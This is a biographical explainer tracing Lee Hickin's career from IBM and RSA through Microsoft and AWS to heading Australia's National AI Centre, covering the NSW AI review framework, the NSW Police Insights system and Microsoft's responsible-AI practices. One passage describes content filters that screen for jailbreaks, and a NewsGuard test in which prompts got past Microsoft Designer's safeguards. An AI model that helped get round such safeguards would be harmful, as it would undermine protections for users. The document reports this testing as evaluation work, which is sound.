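# Lee Hickin: career from Microsoft technology officer to head of Australia's National AI Centre

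## Who is Lee Hickin, and what did they do before 2018?

Lee Hickin is the executive director of Australia's National AI Centre (NAIC), the part of the federal Department of Industry, Science and Resources that helps organisations adopt artificial intelligence. Hickin took the post in 2025 after two long periods at Microsoft, with a spell at Amazon in between.

The National AI Centre says it publishes guidance, tools and templates, supports Australian AI businesses, and backs local centres that help small businesses get started with AI. It cannot make or enforce rules about AI, so its director has to rely on advice and persuasion.

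The phrase "responsible AI", which recurs throughout Hickin's later jobs, means the practices an organisation uses to find and limit harms from the AI it builds or uses. For example, a bank might test whether its loan-scoring model turns down one group of applicants more often than another, and name a person who is accountable for the model's mistakes. Hickin came to this work after about 25 years in mainframes, computer security and connected devices.

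### IBM, Tivoli and RSA

Public accounts of Hickin's early years give little detail, and nearly all of them originate with Hickin. The official biography on the centre's website lists an honours degree in Business and Information Technology from Bournemouth University in England, software engineering at IBM and Tivoli, and a job as a security architect at RSA Security. It gives no years. The same three jobs appear in two profiles titled *Lee Hickin*, one from IPAA ACT, a professional body for public servants in Canberra, and the other from the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD). The profiles match almost word for word, so the second adds no independent confirmation.

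In Microsoft's *Security Track Speaker Bits*, an interview posted on 28 May 2008, Hickin recalled taking a job with IBM in 1993 "running Mainframe systems". A colleague who blogged as TheRockyH published the interview in *Enabling Digital Society*. Hickin was speaking fifteen years after he took the job, but the interview is much closer to that time than the recent biographies are.

Hickin worked on a mainframe, a large central computer that many people in an organisation share. It ran DOS/VSE, an IBM operating system, on top of VM, software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. Running such a system is operations work, which means keeping the machine up and its jobs moving, whereas the biographies call Hickin a software engineer, someone who writes programs. Hickin may well have done both at IBM, though no dated source confirms the engineering. They attribute their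 start in security to "Luck, not Judgement", because they ended up as the security person on that job.

Tivoli made software for managing a company's computers and programs. IBM bought it in March 1996 for $743 million, when it had about 300 staff, and kept running it as a separate company. Tivoli's chief executive, Franklin Moss, told Desmond (2001) that it managed a company's computing from the point of view of its business applications. An administrator working that way first checks whether the payroll system is working, for example, and then finds which server has failed. If Hickin joined Tivoli after the purchase, the move from IBM was a transfer within one corporate group, but the timing is unclear from the available accounts.

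Hickin's work at RSA concerned identity management, which means deciding who may use which computer systems and checking that people are who they claim to be. When an employee logs in, the system checks a password and perhaps a second proof, such as a code from a small device. The account's permissions let a payroll clerk open the payroll records and keep other staff out. Somebody has to create an account for each new employee and close it when they leave. RSA Security (2005) described its products as helping businesses establish "who's who online – and what they can do", and counted about 19,000 customers.

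Sources describe Hickin's role there differently. The biographies call them a "CISSP security architect", someone who designs how the parts of a security system fit together. *Amazon Web Services' IoT lead Lee Hickin returns to Microsoft*, a 2018 report by the trade publication techpartner.news, places them in business development, which is finding customers and partners. The two descriptions are compatible, since a security vendor's sales often depend on someone who can design the product into a customer's network. ADAPT's *Lee Hickin*, a biography from their later Microsoft years, lists consultant, architect, seller and manager among their past roles.

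CISSP stands for Certified Information Systems Security Professional. It requires passing a broad exam on subjects such as access control, network security, cryptography and risk management, and proving several years of paid work in the field. The certification is evidence of breadth and experience, not of skill with any particular product, and security professionals don't legally need it to practise.

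Neither the biographies nor the trade press gives dates for Hickin's jobs at Tivoli and RSA. Both presumably fall between 1993 and 2005, with RSA the later of the two.

### Microsoft, 2005 to 2016

Hickin joined Microsoft in 2005 and stayed in security at first. In April 2007 they were one of six security speakers Microsoft had lined up for Tech Ed, its conference for technical staff in Australia and New Zealand. When interviewed in 2008, they were preparing for a third appearance, with a session on Threat Management Gateway, a product that filtered traffic between an office network and the internet.

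The job combined engineering and salesmanship. When asked what the audience should take away, Hickin said "don't discount Microsoft as a security vendor based on old thinking". They also said that, with a magic wand, they would make the internet "both the safest place to do business and completely uncensored", but conceded that this was easier said than done.

In January 2015, Hickin took over the commercial side of Microsoft's internet of things (IoT) business in Australia. IoT is the practice of putting sensors and small computers into ordinary equipment and connecting them to a network. Microsoft's *Enabling the Internet of Things in the enterprise* (2016) describes low-cost sensors sending data to the cloud, meaning computers in remote data centres that customers rent over the internet. The data becomes useful when someone analyses it and acts on it. For example, a factory that monitors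 a pump's vibration can replace a bearing before it fails.

Hickin's main task was to build a partner channel, the set of firms that build on a vendor's product and bring it to customers. Microsoft had a platform to sell, but a hospital or a warehouse also needs somebody to choose the sensors, write the software and connect everything to existing systems. Microsoft left that work to consultancies and technology firms.

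Microsoft's *Meet the First Strategic IoT Partners in Australia*, dated 20 October 2015, lists the first nine partners. They included BizData, Readify and RAMP RFID, and they already had clients in manufacturing, retail, health and defence. In *Unveiling strategic IoT Partners marks a pivotal moment in innovation*, Hickin explained that Microsoft picked firms that had understood early how much the technology would change their clients' businesses. Hickin also promised "heavy investment" in them.

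The investment turned out to be mostly training and access to people. Partners got a technical and sales course, a line to Microsoft's specialists, and help with their business plans. In an interview with the trade publication ARN, Hickin filled in the terms:

- Partners could build quick prototypes on Microsoft's software to show a customer before committing to a full system.
- They could use whatever hardware and outside software they liked, and Microsoft would make no devices of its own.
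- They kept the intellectual property in what they built, and Microsoft would not go around them to sell directly to their customers.
- Money for marketing or large deals was possible, case by case.

For channel partners, the promise not to sell directly matters most, because a small firm that spends months developing a customer has good reason to fear that the vendor will then take the account. Hickin said openly that the scheme was unfinished ("we are working to figure it all out"). ARN reported that the hardest part was pitching to clients who did not normally buy information technology.

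Microsoft had also set no date for an IoT certification standard, and the industry had not agreed on security standards. Hickin nonetheless said they were "supremely confident" in the platform. The programme fell back on Microsoft's general code of ethics for privacy and ethics.

NEC Australia (2016) announced in March that it had joined the channel, with plans for products in public safety, transport, health and retail. Neither company disclosed in its announcement how much revenue this brought in.

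### Amazon Web Services, 2016 to 2018

In October 2016 Hickin left Microsoft for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business and a direct rival. *Microsoft exec jumps ship to AWS* (Williams, 2016) reported that Hickin would work from Singapore and handle marketing, sales and partner development for the AWS IoT platform. The job was similar to Hickin's previous work but covered a far larger territory: India, Australia and New Zealand, Southeast Asia and South Korea.

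Hickin described the work most clearly in an interview with IoT Hub ahead of the AWS summit in Sydney in April 2018, saying that much IoT data has to stay "at the edge – where the customer's business runs". A machine that must stop when a hand gets too close cannot wait for a response from a distant data centre, and a remote site may lose its connection. Keeping data local also saved money because less had to be sent. AWS sold software called Greengrass that let a local device run code, store data and communicate with nearby devices while offline, then sync with the cloud once the connection returned.

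By then, Hickin's job included machine learning. A new Greengrass feature ran trained models on the device. Hickin described a demonstration planned for the summit, in which staff would prepare a model with Amazon's SageMaker tool and load it onto a video camera, which could then recognise objects, count products or check that a workplace was safe. In remarks to IoT Hub, Hickin discussed the engineering but did not address the fact that a camera checking workplace safety also watches the people who work there.

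Hickin became AWS's regional head of platform technology business development, probably after the April interview, in which IoT Hub still described them as leading IoT. By the end of 2018 they had returned to Microsoft as its national technology officer for Australia.

### Adding up the years

Hickin's first period at Microsoft ended in October 2016, though published accounts disagree. Williams and MediaPost's *Amazon Gets New IoT Lead, From Microsoft* (2016) both reported the departure on 12 October 2016, and techpartner.news gives the same month. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, gave the year as 2015 when it covered the NAIC appointment in March 2025. It also said Hickin spent two years at AWS and returned to Microsoft in 2018, which leaves a year unaccounted for if they left in 2015.

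It also fits the longer count. iTnews' *"Reshaped" National AI Centre to be run by ex-Microsoft Australia CTO* puts the total at 18 years over two periods. None of the accounts gives the month Hickin joined in 2005 or returned in 2018, so the sum has a range:

- First period, 2005 to October 2016: between 10¾ and 11¾ years.
- Second period, 2018 to March 2025: between a little over 6 and just under 7 years, given that Hickin was still speaking for AWS shortly before the April 2018 summit.
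- Total: roughly 17 to 18¾ years.

A total of 18 years is well within that range. If the first period had ended in 2015, the total would be less than 18 years even if Hickin had worked from the first day of 2005 to the last day of 2015. The second period also agrees with Startup Daily's *Artificial intelligence expert Lee Hickin departs Microsoft to become National AI Centre* (2025), which reported that Hickin left after "more than six years".

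In an interview for Community Directors, a publisher for the not-for-profit sector, Place (2026) wrongly credits Hickin with 35 years at Microsoft. Thirty-five years before March 2025 is 1990, three years before the IBM job, and the figure leaves no time for IBM, RSA or Amazon. Place may have confused time at Microsoft with time in the industry, which the biographies put at more than 30 years. Place also dates the appointment to the centre to "midway through last year", but the minister announced it in March 2025. Perhaps Place meant when Hickin got started in the job.

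The table gives Hickin's whole career, including the advisory posts held alongside the paid ones. Two records complete it. RMIT's *Trust & collaboration in a digital world* (2020) identifies Hickin as Microsoft Australia's chief technology officer in May 2020, and Hickin signed *Partnering to do Good Things with AI* (Hickin, 2026) as executive director of the National AI Centre on 20 August 2026. "Supplied biography only" marks a detail supported only by a biography that Hickin or an employer appears to have provided.

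| Dates | Post or qualification | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Undated | BSc (Honours), Business and Information Technology, Bournemouth University | Supplied biography only |
| From 1993 | IBM: mainframe operations; software engineer | Date and mainframe work from Hickin's 2008 interview; engineer title from supplied biography only |
| Undated | Tivoli: software engineer | Supplied biography only |
| Undated, before Microsoft | RSA Security: identity management business development; security architect | techpartner.news; architect title and CISSP from supplied biography only |
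| 2005 to October 2016 | Microsoft: security technology specialist; IoT lead for Australia from January 2015 | techpartner.news, Williams, Information Age |
| October 2016 to 2018 | AWS: IoT lead for Asia Pacific, then head of platform technology business development | Williams, techpartner.news |
| 2018 to 2023 | Microsoft Australia: national technology officer, also known as chief technology officer | techpartner.news, iTnews |
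| In post May 2020 | Chair of Microsoft's Australian Responsible AI Ethics Committee | RMIT |
| About 2021 to 2025 | Member of the New South Wales government's AI advisory committee | Information Age, which counts four years |
| Undated | Member of the federal AI Action Plan committee | Membership from supplied biography only; the minister credited Hickin with contributing to the plan |
| Undated | Member of the board of AI Verify, Singapore's AI testing programme | Board seat from supplied biography only; the minister called it a committee |
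| 2023 to March 2025 | Microsoft: AI technology and policy lead for Asia | iTnews, Information Age |
| 2025 to present | National AI Centre: director, later executive director | Startup Daily, Hickin |

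## What did Hickin do as Microsoft's technology officer in Australia?

From 2018 to 2023 Hickin was Microsoft's national technology officer in Australia, its senior technical representative to governments and large customers. The role involves less say over products than that of an ordinary company's chief technology officer, who decides what engineers build, and more time explaining products and advising customers on projects. According to RMIT, the role dates from the 1990s, when the internet was starting to change how governments communicated. By 2020, Hickin's work in the role centred on trust.

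In August 2017 Microsoft launched two data centres in Canberra to attract government agencies. In April 2018 it became the first of the very large cloud companies to win accreditation for "protected" government data, techpartner.news reported. Protected is a security classification for information whose release could damage the national interest, an organisation or a person. Hickin was then working at Amazon Web Services, which did not yet have the accreditation. Accreditation allowed agencies to move their data to Microsoft, but the company still had to persuade them to do it. Hickin took on that work from Sydney, covering every state and territory, and promised "a deep focus on AI".

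Sources give different titles for what was probably the same job. techpartner.news calls Hickin the national technology officer, but calls James Kavanagh, whom Hickin replaced, the former chief technology officer. The Committee for Economic Development of Australia (CEDA), a policy think tank, uses "National Chief Technology Officer" in *The greatest value of AI lies in areas of society*, an account of one of its livestreams. Most accounts say the role covered Australia, but Information Age says Hickin's work on responsible AI covered Australia and New Zealand. The role may have included New Zealand only for that work.

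### Trust, jobs and open data

At an RMIT webinar in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, Hickin said most people would prefer robotic systems that "help us and work with us" to ones that try to replicate people. They argued that past leaps in industrialisation may have taken away five opportunities but created 15 more. Hickin gave no source for the ratio, which is probably best read as a figure of speech. Even if it were accurate, a displaced worker might not be able to take up any of the 15. On the CEDA livestream, Sean Gallagher of Swinburne University cited modelling in which AI would affect 22 per cent of Australian jobs within five years.

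Hickin based the case for human skills on how quickly people learn. A small child who has seen a few pictures of cats can recognise other breeds and colours, Hickin said, while a machine learning model would need thousands of images to reach limited accuracy. That was a fair description of an image classifier trained from scratch, but it is now outdated because later general-purpose models can often learn a new category from a handful of examples. Hickin also advised everyone to learn to code something, partly to see what code can't solve.

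Hickin worked with governments and agencies on whether people would trust the data and systems behind the pandemic response. They wanted to know how Indigenous, remote and city communities were using the technology, and whether it compromised basic expectations of privacy.

At CEDA, Hickin argued that AI would be most valuable in solving the big problems that communities and countries face, and that restrictions on data sharing and the lack of open data frameworks were among the greatest limits on that. In health, for example, a model trained on one hospital's patients may do poorly at another. Michelle Perugini, who runs the healthcare AI company Presagen, said at the same event that health records are private, their ownership is often unclear, and developers may be unable to combine records from different countries. CEDA's account does not include any explanation from Hickin of how to open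 up data without weakening the protections on it.

Hickin said the data developers have is often old or carries the biases of the time when it was collected. They called "data drifting" the biggest issue, and described a model whose outputs shift as it learns from new data. Engineers also use the term for the reverse, when the model stays the same but the world changes. For example, a model trained on shopping habits in 2019 would have made poor predictions during the lockdowns of 2020.

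They also wanted AI "democratised", meaning that people without data science training or expensive computers should be able to use it. Microsoft sells tools of that kind, so the principle also suited its commercial interests. Hickin's other suggestion was less obviously commercial. They thought too much training money went to the scientific side, and that boards, ministers and service workers needed to understand what AI can and can't ethically do.

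### Microsoft's Australian responsible AI committee

RMIT reported that Hickin chaired Microsoft's Australian Responsible AI Ethics Committee, which aimed to help customers and governments with ethical questions about AI. Information Age instead describes Hickin as head of Microsoft's "ANZ Responsible Office of AI", which it says audits machine learning projects. Auditing a project is a different job from advising a customer on it, because an audit can delay a sale.

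The name in Information Age looks like a garbled version of the Office of Responsible AI, the global unit that reviews Microsoft's higher-risk projects. Hickin may have led a local arm of that office, or chaired a separate committee that worked with it. Neither account lists the committee's members or any decision it made, so it's hard to tell how much power Hickin had to stop a project.

### The New South Wales AI committee

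In March 2021 the New South Wales (NSW) government appointed Hickin to a panel of outside experts and officials that would advise it on its own use of AI. It was the first such committee for any Australian government, according to iTnews' *NSW govt names inaugural AI committee members*. The government had planned for eight members and named 11:

- Ian Oppermann, the state's chief data scientist, as chair
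- Theresa Anderson, a data and AI ethicist
- Fang Chen, a data science professor at the University of Technology Sydney
- Lee Hickin of Microsoft
- Aurelie Jacquet, chair of the Australian standards committee on AI
- Peter Leonard, a business school professor and consultant
- Maria Milosavljevic, chief data officer of Services Australia, the federal welfare agency
- Edward Santow, the federal human rights commissioner
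- Bill Simpson-Young, head of the Gradient Institute, a non-profit that works on AI ethics
- Neil Soderlund, head of the health and government arm of the data firm Quantium
- Martin Stewart-Weeks, a public policy consultant

Hickin was the only panel member from a global technology company. His appointment made sense because a vendor knows what its software can do. It also meant that an employee of a large supplier would help advise that supplier's customers.

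The committee could only advise, a limit Oppermann acknowledged by saying "The issue, of course, is who is listening". Oppermann told InnovationAus that the committee would take a "cautious but deliberate" approach and look at new projects before they began.

Its first big job was to help write an assurance framework, a set of questions agencies use to rate the risk of their own AI projects. Weeks before the framework appeared, the NSW Ombudsman had revealed that the state's revenue office unlawfully used an automated system to recover debts between 2016 and 2019. The system had emptied some vulnerable people's bank accounts without any person checking it.

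The framework became mandatory in March 2022. iTnews' *NSW gov AI projects to face new risk regime* and the law firm guide Gilbert + Tobin's *NSW Government Artificial Intelligence Assurance Framework* describe how it worked:

1. The agency appointed separate senior officers to answer for the use of the AI's output, the project's results, the system's technical performance and the data.
2. Those officers answered questions on community benefit, fairness, privacy and security, transparency, and accountability. They did so throughout the project, and periodically after launch.
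3. They planned measures to reduce the risks they had found, then rated what was left.
4. If the remaining risk was mid-range or higher, the agency sent its assessment to the committee. It also did so if the project cost more than $5 million or drew on the state's Digital Restart Fund.
5. The committee recommended changes. The agency could refuse them, but had to write down its reasons.

Widely available commercial software was exempt if the agency had not customised it.

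The weak point is the third step, because a smaller project reached the committee only if the agency rated its own work as risky. The committee reviewed just 14 projects in its first year and a half, according to documents described in iTnews' *WA agencies made to check AI and automated decision tools' risks*. The Ombudsman had confirmed 275 AI and automated decision tools in the NSW public sector and identified a further 702 from public sources. The comparison is rough, since some of those tools would have been too old, too simple or too low in risk to need a review. There is also evidence that the reviews had some effect, as Brookes reported in *NSW govt to refresh AI framework* that the committee passed about a dozen assessments in its first year and that every one needed changes first.

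Accounts also conflict on whether the framework covered systems already in use. iTnews reported that it was not retrospective. The NSW Department of Customer Service told the state parliament in its *Answers to Questions on Notice* (2024) that the framework did apply to "existing operational systems", and that agencies were responsible for applying it. Both may be right in practice if agencies had to assess old systems but nobody checked. When Abigail Boyd, a Greens member of parliament, asked whether the police had simply assessed their own facial recognition software, the department suggested that she ask the police.

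The committee's changing names make it look like several bodies. The *Strategy Overview* from Digital NSW, the state's digital agency, calls it the "AI Review Committee (formerly the AI Advisory Committee)" and dates its first meeting to April 2021. In 2022, Gilbert + Tobin were still writing of a "soon to be established AI Review Body". The committee is also called the "Assurance Committee", probably after the assurance framework, which the government has since renamed the AI Assessment Framework.

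The government advertised committee terms of up to two years, according to iTnews' *NSW govt calls on AI experts to join new committee*. If Hickin served four years, as Information Age reports, his term must have been renewed at least once. He is not on the current member list in Digital NSW's *AI Review Committee*. Santow now chairs the committee, and its members include an assistant commissioner of the NSW Police Force.

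### The police Insights platform

Insights is the NSW Police Force's own system for sorting through evidence. Microsoft supplied its AI services, which the police fully switched on in February 2021, a month before the government named its committee. The 2018 security accreditation seems to have helped. Gordon Dunsford, the force's technology chief, said in Microsoft's announcement that the company was one of the few that could meet the security requirements.

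NSW Police were taking in about a terabyte of video a day from CCTV, body-worn cameras and dashcams. iTnews' *NSW Police runs AI over evidence using Microsoft Azure* explains that the footage was kept in older storage systems. Officers uploaded its metadata to Insights so that a detective could ask what footage the force held for a certain place and time.

The police used Azure, Microsoft's cloud, for material that needed fast analysis. Software there labelled the objects in each image, and the results went back to Insights. A detective could then search for a vehicle, a backpack, a tie or a type of shoe. Microsoft's *NSW Police steals a march on criminal activity* adds that Insights could combine CCTV and dashcam footage and place the results on a map.

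The system also transcribed recorded interviews. An officer might need two or three hours to type up a 20-minute statement, while Insights did it in seconds or minutes. Microsoft called the accuracy "good-to-great" but published no error rate. An officer would still have to check the text against the recording, since one missing "not" can reverse what a witness said.

Microsoft's main example was a murder and assault investigation with 14,000 pieces of CCTV footage. Insights took in all of it in about five hours, and Microsoft said the same work would otherwise have taken weeks to months. The five hours covers only loading the footage and preparing it for analysis. Detectives then needed days to piece together the person of interest's movements, so days is the fairer figure for comparison. Microsoft didn't give the length of the footage or report how the case ended. Dunsford estimated more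 generally that the system had more than halved the time officers spent on CCTV.

Insights could combine data from different sources as well as label objects. After the 2019–20 bushfires, police used it to combine fire maps with about 17 other sources, including lightning and wind records, and then overlaid location data from the phones of suspected arsonists.

Hickin said in the announcement that it had been "a privilege" to work with the police, and presented Insights as AI working for "the good of the entire community". iTnews covered the announcement after April 2021, when Hickin already sat on the NSW committee. Microsoft identified Hickin only by their company title.

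### Objects and faces

Microsoft said that Insights recognised objects and "does not use facial recognition". It also said this was in line with its June 2020 commitment not to sell facial recognition to police in the United States, though that commitment didn't cover Australian police.

Leaving out faces removes one source of error, but a search for a red backpack can still lead police to the wrong person. Information Age reported that legal academics were worried about "biometric" models in Insights, meaning software that identifies people by physical traits. It didn't specify the trait. Dunsford had talked about finding a person by their gait, which would be biometric, but only as an idea for the future.

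The NSW police did use facial recognition from another supplier. Their PhotoTrac system, which ran on software from the German company Cognitec, compared CCTV images with police photographs of past offenders. A US government laboratory found that a recent version of the algorithm misidentified West African people almost seven times as often as Europeans, and the police were still using the 2011 version. They dropped PhotoTrac in early 2025 but kept other facial recognition tools, according to Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *NSW Police Stop Using Ineffective and Racially Biased Facial Recognition Identification System*. Digital Rights Watch credits public outcry for the decision in *Transparency is not a luxury in police AI* (2026), though the police minister gave no reason. The error rates are not evidence about Insights, which uses different software for a different task.

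### The committee's concern

In November 2021 the NSW committee discussed Insights and raised a concern about bias. The public learned of it only on 1 February 2025, when the Saturday Paper reported on documents from a freedom of information request. According to Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *The Brave New and Inaccurate World of Artificial Intelligence Policing*, the committee feared the system could wrongly mark people as suspects because they often appear in high-crime areas. The Justice and Equity Centre's *NSW Police Force's use of AI raised watchdog concerns* includes an excerpt from the original report that warns of bias in both "crime investigations and prevention efforts".

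This can happen even if the image recognition makes no mistakes. Suppose police investigate ten robberies around one railway station. A commuter who changes trains there every day may appear in the footage for six of them, while the robber, who goes there only to rob, appears in perhaps three. If detectives treat repeated appearances as a sign of guilt, the commuter looks more suspicious than the robber. People in communities that police already watch closely face this risk more often because more cameras are pointed at them.

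This was a warning about what could happen, and neither the committee's reported comments nor the press coverage identifies anyone whom Insights wrongly made a suspect. Sydney Criminal Lawyers suggest that police AI is likely speeding up wrongful convictions, but they cite no such case. Raj Bhaskaran, the lead architect of Insights, said the police had tested and trained the system extensively to avoid bias. The police published no test results with the announcement, so outsiders can't check his claim.

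Microsoft's internal reviews might have helped, but in March 2025 Information Age reported that Hickin had refused to release or even summarise the Office of Responsible AI's audits of Insights. No public reply from Hickin or Microsoft has been found. Microsoft's announcement had described the office's reviews in general terms, without giving their conclusions about Insights. The NSW committee doesn't publish its reports either.

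Information Age also wrote that Hickin "deployed" Microsoft technology to agencies while serving on the committee. That may overstate Hickin's role, because the announcement doesn't specify what Hickin did on the project. The dates show that Hickin held both positions at once, but it isn't known whether Hickin took part in the committee's discussion of Insights, declared an interest or stepped aside.

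## How did Hickin move from Microsoft's AI policy work to the National AI Centre?

In 2023 Hickin left the Australian post to become Microsoft's AI technology and policy lead for Asia, explaining the company's AI rules to audiences across the region and presenting its proposals for international rules. In its biography of Hickin, the National AI Centre describes the role as leading the Asia region for Microsoft's global responsible AI team.

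BFM 89.9's *Shaping AI's Future*, a Malaysian radio interview from 24 January 2024, is an early public record of Hickin's AI policy work at Microsoft. He and Adilah Junid, Microsoft Malaysia's director of legal and government affairs, discussed how the company governs its own AI.

### What Hickin presented in June 2024

The fullest account of the job is a set of slides hosted online by the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology in Japan. The slides present Microsoft's positions, so they are weak evidence of Hickin's own views.

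*Responsible AI at Microsoft* (Hickin, 2024) starts from a survey by the University of Queensland and KPMG Australia, in which 73% of people were concerned about AI's potential risks and 75% would be more willing to trust AI that came with mechanisms to assure its ethical use. People evidently like the idea of assurance, but the survey can't show whether a particular company's assurance is any good.

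Hickin then described how Microsoft builds generative AI, using four functions from a framework by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST):

- Govern: decide who is responsible for what, document the process, and build a culture in which staff think about risk. This work continues through the other three functions.
- Map: find out what could go wrong. Microsoft's teams write an impact assessment, review privacy and security, and do "red teaming", in which people attack a system to expose its failures.
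- Measure: test how often each problem occurs and whether the fixes reduce it.
- Manage: reduce the problems and keep watching after release. Hickin's examples were human review, openness about the use of AI, user control and ongoing monitoring.

The framework is voluntary, and NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) warns against treating it as a checklist. After mapping the risks, an organisation should know enough to make a first decision on whether to build the system. NIST is now revising the framework.

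Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024), which Hickin promoted in the slides, describes how the developers of Copilot Studio, a tool for building chatbots without programming, addressed the risk that a chatbot would give answers its source documents didn't support. They rewrote the standing instructions, and the pass rate on relevant questions rose from 88.6% to 95.7%, while citation accuracy rose from 85% to 90%. Microsoft judged these results good enough to launch. NIST's framework leaves such decisions to each organisation, which sets its own risk tolerance.

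### The review of sensitive uses

Microsoft gives some projects an extra review, under a programme it started in 2017. Staff must report a project if its foreseeable use could have any of three effects:

- It could have serious consequences for someone's legal status or life opportunities. Examples include systems that affect who gets a job, a loan or a place to live.
- It could cause significant physical or psychological injury. A Microsoft witness told Canadian members of parliament, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that this category includes critical infrastructure and systems that vulnerable people might use.
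- It could restrict or undermine human rights.

Foreseeable misuse also triggers a review, even if the team means well. Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* gives similar triggers for customer-facing staff, who may be the first to hear what a buyer plans to do.

Reviewers then set requirements for the project, and a panel considers the cases with the greatest potential impact. In one of Microsoft's examples, a chatbot that answers questions about workplace benefits might also make up an answer about an employee's performance. The remedies include limiting the questions it will answer and blocking its access to private data.

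The programme had received more than 900 submissions since 2019, about 300 of them in 2023. Nearly 70% of the 2023 cases involved generative AI. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* counts more than 450 sensitive-use reviews in the year to June 2026.

Those figures measure workload and are weak evidence of how strict the reviewers are. Reviewers can evidently stop a sale, since Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reports that Microsoft turned down a Californian police department that wanted real-time facial recognition in body-worn and dashboard cameras. Outsiders have much less information about the sales that reviewers allow. For example, Hickin would not release the audits of Insights, a New South Wales police system.

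### Filters around the model

Hickin also presented a diagram of the safety system that Microsoft offers customers who build on its models. A question passes through it like this:

1. A user types a question into the customer's application.
2. The application adds a system message, which contains standing instructions for the model, and grounding, which is the source material the answer should rely on.
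3. A filter called Azure AI Content Safety checks the combined text.
4. The model writes a response.
5. The filter checks that response before the application displays it.

The filter checks for hateful, sexual and violent material, content about self-harm, and "jailbreaks", which are attempts to get a model to ignore its rules. It scores the severity of the content, and customers can choose how severe content must be before the filter blocks it. A counselling service, for example, may need to allow conversations that a children's game should block.

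A test of Microsoft's image generator, Designer, showed that filters miss some problematic images. NewsGuard, which rates news sources, asked Designer for pictures supporting well-known false stories. Of the 275 images it made, 33 (12%) were problematic. Microsoft improved the safeguards, reran the prompts that had got through, and reported a new rate of 3.6%.

That fits 10 out of the original 275. It can't be a share of 33 images, since it would come to 1.2 of them. If it is 10 out of 275, nearly a third of the prompts that got past the old safeguards also got past the new ones.

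A content filter also misses harm caused by a model's decision rather than its wording, such as unfairly refusing someone a loan in polite language. Catching that requires the kind of testing Hickin described under "measure", done on the customer's own data.

### Proposals for international rules

The last part of the slides moved from one company's controls to rules for every country. It drew on Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a book that combines the company's proposals with outside experts' studies of bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency and the International Civil Aviation Organization. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, released the book on 17 May 2024 in a post on the company's blog, *Global governance* (Smith and Crampton, 2024).

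Hickin listed three aims: managing risks of global significance, making national rules compatible, and spreading access to AI. The strongest measures addressed global risk, which in the book includes AI that helps someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Hickin proposed that AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, develop shared standards. Governments would also require notice when a company develops a highly capable model, and would license compute providers, the companies that rent out computers for training such models.

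The Microsoft book explains how these measures would work together. A developer would notify its home government before training began. The compute provider would check for proof of that notice, much as a bank checks who its customers are, and would separately report any customer using a very large amount of computing power. Governments could then compare these reports with the developers' notices. A report without a matching notice would suggest an undeclared model.

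Later, a provider would need a licence to supply computing for such models. To get one, it would have to secure its data centres and confirm that its customers had passed safety checks. The scheme would have trouble if a developer outside the agreement trained on its own machines, because neither record would exist.

It also depends on which models count as highly capable. At the time, the United States required notice from developers that used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model, while the European Union applied extra scrutiny above 10^25, a tenth as much. Microsoft conceded that computing power doesn't directly indicate danger, and that the thresholds would need revision as training became more efficient.

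Microsoft is a large compute provider, so it was proposing to regulate its own business, but it could also benefit. When Smith called for licensing of powerful models in 2023, GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI's rewards and minimize its risks?* pointed out that licences could shield established companies from competition. Microsoft already had nearly 350 people working on governance, which a newcomer would struggle to match. The proposals leave out most small AI firms because they cover only the most capable models and the computing behind them. The burden would be greatest for a new cloud company hoping to host those models.

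### Singapore and Malaysia

Hickin's regional work also included a role with AI Verify, Singapore's AI testing programme. CDOTrends' *Singapore Doubles Down on Responsible AI* describes AI Verify as a testing framework and software toolkit that the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, developed with companies.

In June 2023 Singapore launched the AI Verify Foundation to bring in open-source developers from around the world. Microsoft's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation to shape the future of international AI* (2023) lists the company as one of seven premier members, along with the agency, Google, IBM and others. Premier members guide the programme's direction. More than 60 general members had also joined.

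Microsoft took part in the AI Verify Foundation, but the foundation's launch notice does not mention Hickin. He may have represented Microsoft there, though no first-hand Singaporean record is available to confirm the post or its dates.

Information Age reported that Hickin called for both "guardrails to protect society" and "flexibility to address global issues" at a Malaysia Digital Economy Corporation roundtable in Malaysia in 2024. This evidence is also second-hand. The radio interview, a separate event, confirms only that he was speaking about AI policy in Malaysia that year. Supporters and opponents of new AI laws could both accept the remark, because it leaves open who sets the guardrails and whether they would be binding.

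### The centre before Hickin

The Australian government launched the National AI Centre in December 2021 inside CSIRO, the national science agency. Data61, CSIRO's data and digital research arm, ran it. The trade publication FST reported that the centre and four separate AI and digital capability centres would share A$53.8 million over four years, as part of a A$124.1 million AI Action Plan. Small and medium-sized enterprises were a priority from the start.

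The National AI Centre's first director, Stela Solar, also came from Microsoft. Solar was the company's global director of AI solutions when CSIRO hired them, and CSIRO praised their work on changing business models with AI (CSIRO, 2021). InnovationAus' *Govt poaches Microsoft AI head to lead new centre* reports that Solar spent seven years at Microsoft in Seattle after three in Sydney. Solar's background was in sales and strategy, while Hickin's combined sales, engineering and policy.

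Under Solar, the centre set up a Responsible AI Network of experts, regulators and training organisations. It also ran the AI Sprint, a competition for start-ups. More than 190 applied and ten reached the final, according to Startup Daily. Dragonfly Thinking, a company from the Australian National University that uses AI to help people think through difficult policy and business problems, won support worth about A$300,000.

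In 2024 the government moved the centre from CSIRO to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. That year's budget provided A$21.6 million over four years to "reshape" it, iTnews reported. The original A$53.8 million also paid for the four other centres, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

Solar left on 15 November 2024, six months after the government announced the transfer. Brandon How, in *Gig guide*, a column on appointments for InnovationAus, quoted the minister, Ed Husic, crediting Solar's team with Australia's first set of AI safety standards. A later *Gig Guide* column, also by How, reported that Solar had joined the consultancy Accenture. Neither column gives the transfer as the reason Solar left.

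### The March 2025 appointment

Husic announced Hickin as the new director on LinkedIn over the weekend of 15–16 March 2025. The minister called Hickin "an ideal fit" because Hickin understood how industry could use AI and had helped governments shape policy on it. Husic cited Hickin's 30 years of commercial experience and involvement in AI Verify, the New South Wales committee and the federal AI Action Plan.

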